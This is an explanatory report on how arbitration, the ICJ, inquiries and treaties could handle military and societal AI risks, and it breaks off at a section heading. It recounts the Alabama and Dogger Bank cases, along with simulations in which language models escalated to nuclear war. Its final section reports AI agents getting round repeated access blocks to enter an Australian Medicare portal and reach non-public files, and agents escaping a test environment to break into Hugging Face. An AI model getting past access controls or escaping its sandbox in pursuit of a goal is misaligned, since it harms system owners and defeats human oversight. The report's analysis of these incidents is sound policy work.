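# International arbitration and global organisations in the governance of military and societal risks from AI

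## What kinds of AI risk and dispute could reach an international body?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, inspections and procedures that states use to try to manage dangers from AI that no single government can contain. Most of the institutions involved are much older than AI, and none was designed for it. The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, has a General Assembly in which all 193 members vote and a Security Council of fifteen that can order states to act. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague decides legal disputes between states, and two states can also set up a tribunal for a single case. Specialised agencies do technical work, such as the inspections of nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No worldwide treaty on AI gives any of these bodies powers over it.

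At a Security Council briefing in September 2026, speakers warned that AI systems could soon improve themselves, Arab News reported. The same month, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

### Military risks

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes such weapons from remotely piloted drones, which a person controls throughout, and from AI-assisted systems, which may track targets or recommend an attack while an operator decides whether to fire.

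On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had sent the group towards a petrol station, and the drone's onboard software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, as retold by Hindustan Times. Both armies have reason to want such weapons because radio jamming is heavy along the front, and it can't stop a drone that works without a control link.

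Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communications and procedures through which a government detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The American network has more than 200 components, and parts of it, including early-warning sensors, already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. The best-known warning of what could go wrong predates modern AI. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, at its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. It is debatable how close this came to war, because Petrov did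 not have the authority to order retaliation.

Petrov doubted the warning because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an AI warning system could also report an attack that is not happening, and that nobody could observe how it reached its conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* places the danger earlier, in the false confidence that AI may give leaders in all the information they use to decide. If that is right, keeping a human in charge of the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar and common sense, but an officer whose sources have all passed through similar software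 might have nothing to check a warning against.

Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict grows beyond what either side intended. The evidence about AI's role in it comes from simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time each turn, and the program sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose move was changed was told that it was an accident. In two games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear step (a final warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the random change turned it into all-out nuclear war. No model chose even a minimal concession in any game.

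Payne built the accidents into the game, so it gives no estimate of how often real ones would happen. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness from a larger test, which put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and ran each prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The format was multiple choice, which is not how a defence ministry would use such a system. Still, a staff that relied on advice this unstable would struggle to send an adversary consistent signals, which matter a great deal in a crisis.

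### Societal risks

Civilian risks from AI involve companies, criminals and intelligence services more often than armies, so it is harder to say which state, if any, should be held responsible.

The most familiar risk is AI-enabled cyberattack. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations around the world. It said the model had carried out most of the operation and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. The attribution to China is based on the company's own investigation.

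The use of AI to help make biological weapons is further from causing actual harm. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that screening software at companies that sell made-to-order DNA missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and helped the industry to patch the software. A dangerous sequence is also far from being a working weapon. But customers can order DNA from abroad, so a country that screens orders carefully is still exposed to lax screening elsewhere.

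Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", Arab News reported. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which is a small-scale example of loss of control. The case for a catastrophic loss of control rests on argument and extrapolation, and governments differ widely in how much weight they give it.

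Other harm crosses borders without any break-in. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on the social network X. The department said Russian operators had used them for an AI-enhanced propaganda campaign, often under invented American identities. Whether the campaign broke any rule of international law is much less certain than where it came from.

### Setting rules, checking compliance and settling disputes

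International bodies do three jobs that are easy to confuse. They set rules by giving states a place to negotiate and a procedure for adopting a text. They check compliance, which international lawyers call verification, by gathering and assessing evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. And they settle disputes by helping the parties reach a settlement or by deciding the case.

An international body can set rules only if governments have enough common interest to agree on a text. Inspectors can verify compliance only if they have access and something they can see or measure. A tribunal can make a binding decision only if the states in the dispute have accepted its authority and there is a rule precise enough to apply.

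States could agree to limit autonomous weapons and still have little means of verifying compliance. A treaty might, for example, ban drones that choose their own targets but allow "last-mile" autonomy, in which a person picks the target and software steers the drone for the final seconds. According to Hindustan Times, the two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision, and inspectors would probably find evidence of that only in wreckage after a strike.

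North Korea's nuclear programme is a harder case, because a long-standing treaty and a professional inspectorate already exist and have not settled the dispute. In autumn 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, for a resolution calling on North Korea to return to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and to comply with IAEA safeguards, the agency's checks against diversion of nuclear material to weapons. North Korea, China and Russia voted against it, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026).

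Settling a dispute through arbitration does not create rules for everyone, because an award binds only the parties to the case. Other governments may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to change what they do.

### Treaties, soft law and consent

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and resolutions that state expectations without creating treaty obligations. Most of what governments have said to one another about AI is soft law.

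In 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association describes this as a nonbinding consensus. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons; Israel and North Korea are the other two. These statements may well reflect real policy, but a later government could drop one without breaking a treaty.

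An advantage of soft law is that it can pass despite objections. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, adopted a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The drafters want to prevent a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI, and to widen developing countries' access to it. The vote created no treaty obligations, even for the states that supported it. A Chinese resolution on AI cooperation had won the support of 140 countries in July 2024, so the size of a majority gives some indication of what governments will tolerate.

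A treaty normally binds only the states that have accepted it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is a clear example because it binds none of the nine nuclear-armed states. At its first review conference, which ended in December 2026, the 75 parties called on those states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. The news agency AP reported that all nine boycotted the meeting.

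Two kinds of international obligation can bind a state that has not specifically agreed to them. Customary international law, meaning general practice that states accept as law, can bind a state that has signed nothing, though a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming may be exempt. Some Security Council decisions also bind every UN member, including those that voted against them, because members consented to this power when they accepted the UN Charter. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such a decision.

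Defenders of the consent principle reasonably argue that governments are more likely to keep rules they chose, and that few would join a system in which a hostile majority could legislate for them. But the principle also means that the states with the most dangerous technology can decline the rules that matter most.

### The peaceful means in the UN Charter

Consent also shapes how states settle quarrels. Article 33 of the Charter applies to any dispute whose continuation is likely to endanger international peace and security, and obliges the parties to seek a peaceful solution "first of all". The text, in the United Nations' *Chapter VI*, lists the means without defining them. In ordinary usage they are:

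- Negotiation: the parties talk directly, and nothing results unless they agree.
- Enquiry: an impartial commission establishes what happened and usually leaves the legal consequences open.
- Mediation: a third party helps the talks along and may suggest terms, which the parties are free to reject.
- Conciliation: a commission studies the whole dispute and recommends a settlement, again without binding force.
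- Arbitration: a tribunal that the parties choose or help to choose makes an award that binds them.
- Judicial settlement, or adjudication: a standing court such as the ICJ gives a binding judgment.
- Regional agencies or arrangements: an organisation such as the African Union deals with a dispute in its own region.
- Other peaceful means: anything else on which the parties agree, such as a joint technical commission.

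The Security Council can call on the parties to use these means, but Article 33 does not itself require them to go to court. The best means for a dispute depends on what the parties disagree about.

### Disputes over facts, over meaning and over what the rule should be

Whether the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike chose its own target is a factual dispute. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news outlet's summary of the investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, that none was transmitting, and that experts could read the code on an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. This evidence is fairly strong, but all of it comes from Ukrainian experts and officials. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. A tribunal or commission of enquiry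 could appoint independent specialists to examine the minicomputer and its code, and could hear Russia's explanation if Russia agreed to take part.

Even if both governments accepted the findings, they could still disagree about what the law required. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. It obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains. The governments could disagree, for example, about whether a commander who launches a weapon without knowing exactly what it will strike has taken feasible precautions. Judges and arbitrators routinely answer such questions about the meaning of a rule from its text, its purpose and earlier decisions, and they need no new treaty to do so.

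Existing law cannot settle whether states should ban such weapons altogether. Some governments consider that law adequate, while others want a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place. A tribunal that tried to choose between these policies would be making law without authority from the states, and the military powers that oppose binding rules would have strong reasons to ignore its ruling. Of the listed means, only negotiation fits, perhaps with a mediator's help, and it is slow. In November 2026 the CCW parties, who decide by consensus, agreed to two more years of talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

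Real disputes usually mix questions of fact, existing duties and new rules. If AI agents in one country attacked a hospital network in another, the first country's government might deny that the agents ran on its territory, argue that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the attack, and refuse to discuss a licensing treaty that would have made the attack less likely. A tribunal with authority over the case could rule on whether the agents ran there and whether the government's precautions were reasonable, but the treaty would bind the government only if it chose to join.

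## How do arbitration and the other ways of settling disputes between states work?

If the two governments in the hospital case wanted a ruling, both would first have to consent to a tribunal. A government can consent before any dispute exists, by accepting a treaty with an arbitration clause, or after a dispute arises, through an agreement written for that case. Much of the procedure is meant to stop a government that has consented from backing out later.

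### An arbitration from notice to award

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Optional Rules for Arbitrating Disputes Between Two States* (1992) set out the usual steps in an arbitration between states. The court's current rules, the *PCA Arbitration Rules* (2012), draw on these and three other older sets, but the 1992 rules are easier to follow because they deal only with states.

The claimant sends the other state a notice of arbitration through diplomatic channels. The notice identifies the arbitration agreement, the treaty in dispute, the claim and the remedy the claimant wants. The case begins on the day the notice arrives.

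The two states can agree on one, three or five arbitrators. If they have not agreed within thirty days, there will be three. Each state appoints one, and those two choose a third to preside. A state could try to stall by refusing to appoint anyone, so the other state can ask an appointing authority, a person or institution empowered to make the appointment, to choose the missing arbitrator. It can do this thirty days after notifying the first state of its own appointment. If the states never agreed on an appointing authority, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration designates one. Either state can challenge an arbitrator over justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality or independence. If an arbitrator stops taking part, the others may finish the case.

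The arbitrators decide objections to their own authority (jurisdiction). The arbitration clause counts as an agreement separate from the treaty that contains it, so a state cannot avoid arbitration by arguing that the treaty is void.

The tribunal applies whatever law the parties choose. If they have chosen none, it applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, with earlier rulings and scholarly writing as aids. If both states agree, it may decide by what is fair instead. This freedom could be useful for disputes over AI, which few treaties mention, because two governments could write the standard of conduct they want into their agreement to arbitrate.

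Evidence would be harder to obtain. Each state must prove the facts it relies on. Arbitrators can call for documents, hear witnesses, inspect property, appoint their own experts and order interim measures to protect either side's rights while the case runs, but they can't search a building or seize a server. If a government withholds a document, the tribunal notes the refusal and may decide on the evidence it has.

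In a dispute over what an AI agent did, the best evidence would probably be logs and model files held by the accused government or by a company on its territory. Hearings are private unless both states agree otherwise, but each side must give its opponent whatever it gives the tribunal. A government might be willing to show three arbitrators how a valuable AI system works but refuse to show a rival. Appointing a neutral expert doesn't solve this under the standard rules, because each side may examine any document the expert relied on. The parties would have to agree on a narrower procedure of their own.

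If the respondent files no defence or fails to appear, the case continues. The arbitrators decide by majority and give written reasons, unless the parties have agreed that none are needed. The award is final and binding, and the tribunal may publish it only if both states consent. The parties promise to carry out the award without delay, but the rules provide no way to force them to.

### The Alabama claims

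The case that did most to make arbitration respectable grew out of the American Civil War. In July 1862 a warship built in Birkenhead for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, left port on what looked like a sea trial. The American minister in London had given the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but the order to detain it came too late. Its crew armed it in the Azores and named it the *Alabama*. It captured or burned more than sixty merchant ships before a Union warship sank it in 1864. The United States demanded that Britain, which had been neutral in the war, pay for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other British-built raiders.

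The dispute continued for years after the war. Some American politicians wanted Britain to pay for prolonging the war, which could have meant billions of dollars, and some suggested Canada as payment. In 1869 the US Senate rejected a first settlement by 54 votes to 1.

By 1871 both governments had strong reasons to settle. Britain faced an unstable Europe and could not easily defend Canada. It also had the world's largest merchant fleet, and if neutral shipyards could lawfully supply raiders, American yards might supply Britain's enemies in its next war. The United States wanted money for its shipowners, a firm rule on how neutrals should behave, and a chance to refinance its heavy war debt in London.

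In the Treaty of Washington, signed that May, Britain expressed regret for the ships' escape and agreed to a tribunal of five. Britain and the United States each named one member, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the others. The treaty's rules for the tribunal required a neutral to use due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to stop anyone fitting out such ships in its ports. Britain denied that this had been the law in 1862 but let the arbitrators judge its conduct as if it had been, a concession that did much to decide the case.

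The arbitration still nearly collapsed when the United States also claimed the cost of prolonging the war and Britain threatened to leave. The arbitrators rescued it in June 1872 by announcing that international law gave no basis for such a claim. In September they awarded the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign, but Britain paid within a year.

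As in many imagined AI disputes, a private company in one country had built the thing that did the damage elsewhere. But the harm was over by the time the tribunal met, and money could compensate for it. Neither government had to give up a weapon or reveal how one worked.

### What the Permanent Court of Arbitration does

The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which states founded at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, helps to run arbitrations but, despite its name, decides no cases itself. A separate tribunal decides each case and then dissolves. Each member can put up to four people on a list of potential arbitrators, but the parties to a dispute don't have to choose from it. A permanent staff passes papers between the parties, keeps documents safe, manages the money and arranges hearings. If the parties have agreed to it, the Secretary-General can also appoint arbitrators or rule on challenges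 to them.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 251 cases that year. Of these, 119 arose from contracts with a state or other public body, 116 were claims by investors against states, and seven were of other kinds. Only nine were disputes between states. That small number is not unusual, since the organisation has supported a little over 35 tribunals and commissions between states in twenty-five years, according to its *PCA Arbitration in the Public Interest*.

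Some of these cases move quickly. The European Union challenged a British ban on fishing for sandeel, a small fish that seabirds eat, before a tribunal set up in November 2024. The arbitrators ruled the following April. Both sides took part, under a trade agreement that set a timetable.

In 2016, Pakistan requested arbitration with India over hydroelectric dams under their treaty on the Indus rivers, but the arbitrators first met only in January 2023. India has rejected their authority, and in 2025 it declared the treaty itself "in abeyance". The arbitrators ruled that this did not affect their jurisdiction, and in August 2025 they issued an award on how to interpret the treaty. So a state that has consented to arbitration in a treaty cannot stop a case by staying away, though this award may not change anything on the rivers.

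### Commissions of inquiry and the Dogger Bank incident

The Hague convention of 1899 recommended commissions of inquiry for factual disputes that involved neither honour nor vital interests. The governments in dispute stayed free to decide what to do about a commission's report.

Five years later the idea faced a severe test. On the night of 21 October 1904 Russia's Baltic Fleet, on its way to fight Japan, opened fire on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Its officers thought Japanese torpedo boats were among them. The shelling sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and wounded several others, and the Russian ships also hit one another. In Britain, which was Japan's ally, the public was furious. The government prepared the Royal Navy for action, and British cruisers followed the Russian fleet south.

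Russia was already struggling against Japan and could not risk making a second naval enemy. An inquiry meant that it did not have to admit fault at once and that its fleet could sail on, though a few officers had to stay behind as witnesses. The British government wanted satisfaction without a war and was confident of the facts. France was Russia's ally and had just settled its colonial quarrels with Britain, so it had good reason to press both sides to accept the inquiry.

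Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the evidence in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that no torpedo boats had been there, and a majority found that the firing was not justified. They added that their findings did not discredit the Russian admiral's military ability or humanity, which made the report easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

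The two governments had asked the admirals on the Dogger Bank commission to say who was responsible and to what degree, which went further than the convention had intended. Later commissions have usually kept more closely to finding facts. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which lists Dogger Bank as its first inquiry, still offers a set of rules for such commissions.

The Dogger Bank inquiry seems to be the best historical model for handling a military accident involving AI. Frightened crews mistook fishing boats for warships, and targeting software can make the same kind of mistake. An inquiry also lets a government blame a malfunction without first conceding that it broke the law. But the 1899 convention required states to help a commission only "as fully as they may think possible", and a modern government may disclose very little when the evidence is the code of a weapon still in use.

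### The International Court of Justice

The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges for nine-year terms. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench can add a judge for its case, but it can't otherwise choose who hears the case. The UN pays the court's running costs, whereas arbitrating states pay for their tribunal.

Membership of the UN gives a state access to the ICJ without subjecting it to the court's jurisdiction. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014) describes three main routes by which states consent:

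- A special agreement, in which two states refer an existing dispute to the court. Both want a ruling, so neither is likely to contest jurisdiction.
- A compromissory clause, which sends future disputes about a treaty to the court. It covers only that treaty, so a state cannot use it to complain about everything else its opponent has done.
- An optional declaration, by which a state accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Governments often attach exceptions.

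A state can also consent after another state has filed a case against it, though few do. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has an optional declaration in force. A country that wanted to sue the United States or China over AI would therefore need a treaty with a suitable clause, and there is no worldwide treaty on AI.

A full case usually takes years. Meanwhile, a state can ask for provisional measures, which are orders to prevent imminent and irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. The judges first check that they probably have jurisdiction. They can act fast by legal standards. In 2022 they took eighteen days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, though Russia ignored the order. An order within eighteen days might be soon enough to stop a government from destroying evidence or deploying a disputed system, but it would be far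 too late to stop a cyberattack that AI agents carry out over a weekend.

The ICJ can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask it any legal question, and authorised specialised agencies can ask about legal matters within their own work. Individual states can't ask, but a majority in the Assembly can, even if the states whose conduct is at issue object. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would.

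### Military activities at sea

Governments are more willing to let judges settle disputes about fishing than disputes about military activities. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 makes binding settlement compulsory for most disputes between its parties, which is unusual for a worldwide treaty. But Article 298(1)(b) lets a state exclude disputes about military activities. The state can do this when it joins or at any later time, as *Optional Exceptions to Applicability of Compulsory Procedures Entailing Binding Decisions* (2009) explains.

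UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause* lists Britain, France, Russia, China and Ukraine among the states that have used the exception for military activities in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States can later withdraw the exception, as Argentina did in 2012, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*. The United States has never joined the convention. A draft declaration for joining it, which UNCLOS Debate reproduces, would have gone further and claimed for each state the exclusive right to decide which of its activities were military.

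Tribunals have not accepted that a state's own description of its activities is always decisive. The 2016 South China Sea award between the Philippines and China was the first to interpret the exception for military activities (Damrosch 2017). The arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff at a reef between Philippine marines and Chinese government ships, but they ruled on China's construction of artificial islands because China itself had described the work as civilian.

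A tribunal may have jurisdiction over only part of an incident, as happened in a case between Ukraine and Russia. In November 2018 Russian forces intercepted three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, arrested the crews and began criminal proceedings against them. Ukraine started an arbitration the following April. In June 2022, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal ruled unanimously that much of the confrontation at sea was military and outside its jurisdiction. It found that Russia's actions after the arrests were not military, so Ukraine could pursue that part of the case. The tribunal left the exact dividing point for later. In 2024 Russia successfully challenged two of the arbitrators, and the next hearing was due only in 2026, seven years after the case began.

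These decisions suggest how a similar exception might work in an AI treaty. It would almost certainly cover an autonomous weapon in combat, but might not cover a data centre that a government had presented as commercial, even if the armed forces also used it. That would give some protection against states that relabel a facility as military once a case begins. The exception would still leave the most dangerous uses outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, and the military powers would probably insist on it before signing.

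### Two attempts to bring nuclear weapons before the court

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the International Court of Justice agreed, by thirteen votes to one, to answer a question about nuclear weapons. On the same day, the court voted eleven to three against answering a similar question from the World Health Organization, because the legality of using such weapons lay outside that agency's work. A technical agency that wanted an opinion on military AI could meet the same objection.

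In 1996, the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively banned them. They split seven to seven on a paragraph declaring the threat or use of nuclear weapons "generally" contrary to the law of armed conflict, as the Court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) puts it. The paragraph passed only on the president's casting vote, according to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. The judges could not say definitively whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

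The tie makes the court look more evenly divided over nuclear weapons than it was. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought the prohibition had no exceptions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), a campaigners' account. So ten of the fourteen considered nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. Even so, the opinion left open the situation nuclear powers most rely on to justify their arsenals, and none of them disarmed because of it.

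On autonomous weapons, the judges could probably give a firmer answer about existing duties than about a ban that states had failed for years to negotiate.

In its 1996 opinion, the court unanimously found that states have a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and to bring those talks to a conclusion. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sought a binding judgment on that duty by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction through optional declarations, and none of the other six agreed to take part.

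The three remaining cases failed before the court considered whether anyone had broken the law. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight on whether a legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claim. The president's casting vote decided that none had, and the judges then voted nine to seven not to proceed with the case. The cases against India and Pakistan failed on the same ground, each by nine votes to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's summary, *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

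The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent, in this case Britain, was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant opposed its views. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the Marshall Islands urged all nuclear powers in 2013 to intensify their efforts, without accusing any of them of breaking the law. In February 2014 it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations, but it said this at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, and it did not mention British conduct. The majority also refused to treat the court case itself as proof of the dispute, because a state should have a chance to respond before its opponent sues.

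Vice-President Yusuf objected that awareness was a new and subjective test. He thought a dispute had begun to form before the filing and had become clearer during the proceedings. His view fits common sense better, since the two governments clearly disagreed by the time of the hearings. President Abraham, who took the other side, had expressed reservations about this line of decisions when the court first developed it, but he considered himself bound by it.

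The eight judges who voted in Britain's favour included all five from the permanent members of the Security Council. Smaller countries notice this sort of pattern, but it doesn't prove that nationality decided the case, because the judges from Japan, Italy and India voted the same way and the test had some support in earlier judgments.

A government preparing a case about AI could avoid this defeat by sending one diplomatic note that named the state, the conduct and the legal duty. The changes Britain made to its declaration in 2017 would be harder to get around. Britain excluded claims about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the non-proliferation treaty had also consented and joined the case, and it began to require six months' notice of any claim. A state that fears a case over AI could similarly add an exception for AI before anyone filed.

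### When a company brings a claim against a state

Individuals and companies cannot sue a state at the ICJ, but many can take one to arbitration. Thousands of investment treaties promise foreign investors protections and let them bring claims without asking their own government. The Permanent Court of Arbitration opened its services to disputes between states and private parties in the 1930s. According to *Dispute Settlement*, published by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), the court's 1962 rules influenced the creation of the main centre for such cases, at the World Bank.

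*Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) explains how an AI company might use these treaties. Suppose a firm builds a data centre and sells an AI service in a country with no AI law. The country later classifies the service as high-risk, orders the firm to disclose its source code and requires expensive changes to the data centre.

The firm would first need a treaty between its home country and the host country, and an investment that the treaty covers. A data centre is a fairly clear example of such an investment. It is much less clear that a service customers access only through subscriptions would count, although a licence or local servers would help the firm's argument.

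The firm could then claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment, a broad promise that some tribunals have read as protecting an investor's legitimate expectations. It would argue that it had invested in reliance on the old legal framework, which the new rules disrupted. It could also claim indirect expropriation, in which the state leaves the owner in possession but destroys most of the investment's value. Forced disclosure of source code might qualify if it exposed the firm's main asset to competitors. A firm that the state kept out on security grounds might also have a claim, but only under treaties that protect investors before they enter the market.

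Tribunals usually award money rather than strike down laws, so a state that lost could keep its AI rules if it was willing to pay. States also have good defences, because tribunals have often accepted that a government may regulate for a genuine public purpose, and some treaties contain exceptions for security. In 2016 arbitrators rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets and ordered the company to pay seven million dollars towards Uruguay's costs. A country would probably be in a strong position if its AI safety rules were reasonable, applied equally to local and foreign firms, and gave firms time to adjust.

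A claim can influence policy without succeeding. While Philip Morris was pursuing a similar case against Australia, which it also lost, New Zealand delayed its own plain packaging law to see what happened. A rich country can afford to defend such a case for several years. A poorer one that wants to inspect an AI company's models might decide that the risk is too great, even if its lawyers expect to win.

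Eftekhar calls AI disputes under investment treaties "a very likely, if not an already existing, scenario", but identifies no actual claim against a state's AI rules. Such a claim could exist without being identifiable from public records, because the Permanent Court of Arbitration publishes details only as far as confidentiality allows. Some entries in its list of cases for 2025 give little more than the names of the parties and the arbitrators.

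## What would happen if one country's AI system harmed another country?

An AI company protected by a suitable investment treaty can take a foreign government straight to arbitration. A government harmed by a foreign company's AI system has no equivalent claim against the company, but it can go to national courts or try to hold the company's home state responsible under international law.

The rules of state responsibility cover when a wrongful act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, wrote these rules down in 2001. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law. A claimant has to show that the other state owed it an obligation, that someone's conduct broke it, and that the conduct counts as the state's own. No international court has yet applied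 these rules to an AI agent, so any answer rests partly on analogy.

### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's research team had an internal model search the internet for information about public spending on medicine. According to *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's briefing in New York that September, the model got round repeated blocks and entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it reached both public and non-public files.

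Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained how the breach happened. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The Australian government also believed that no personal information was involved.

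OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email the next day. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government websites looked normal and had reached only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

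After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found the Australian breach. The agent in the Hugging Face case had escaped from a closed test environment, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* said the agent found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several systems in pursuit of its assigned goal. That break-in was mainly a matter for American law because Hugging Face is an American company, but in the Medicare case an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's computers.

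### Was there a breach of international law?

Australia would first have to name an obligation that the United States owed it. Both countries are parties to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires governments to make intentional hacking a crime. The United States has had such a law since the 1980s, so a single hack by an American company would not put the US government in breach of the convention.

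A claim based on sovereignty would be more promising. Under settled law, one state's officials may not exercise power on another's territory without consent, for example by searching an office there. Governments disagree about how far this rule covers remote access to a computer. France considers a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems a breach of its sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no specific rule of this kind for cyber operations, and that they are unlawful only if they break some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another country's affairs. An agent looking for medical statistics did not break that ban, because it was not coercing anyone.

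So even if American officials had run the agent themselves, Australia might have lost. Governments routinely spy on one another's networks, and few lawyers think international law prohibits espionage as such. The Medicare agent read some files and left a small one behind. If it had shut down a hospital, Australia's claim would have been much stronger, because governments that accept a rule on sovereignty in cyberspace generally regard physical harm or the loss of an important service as a violation.

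### Would the agent's conduct count as American conduct?

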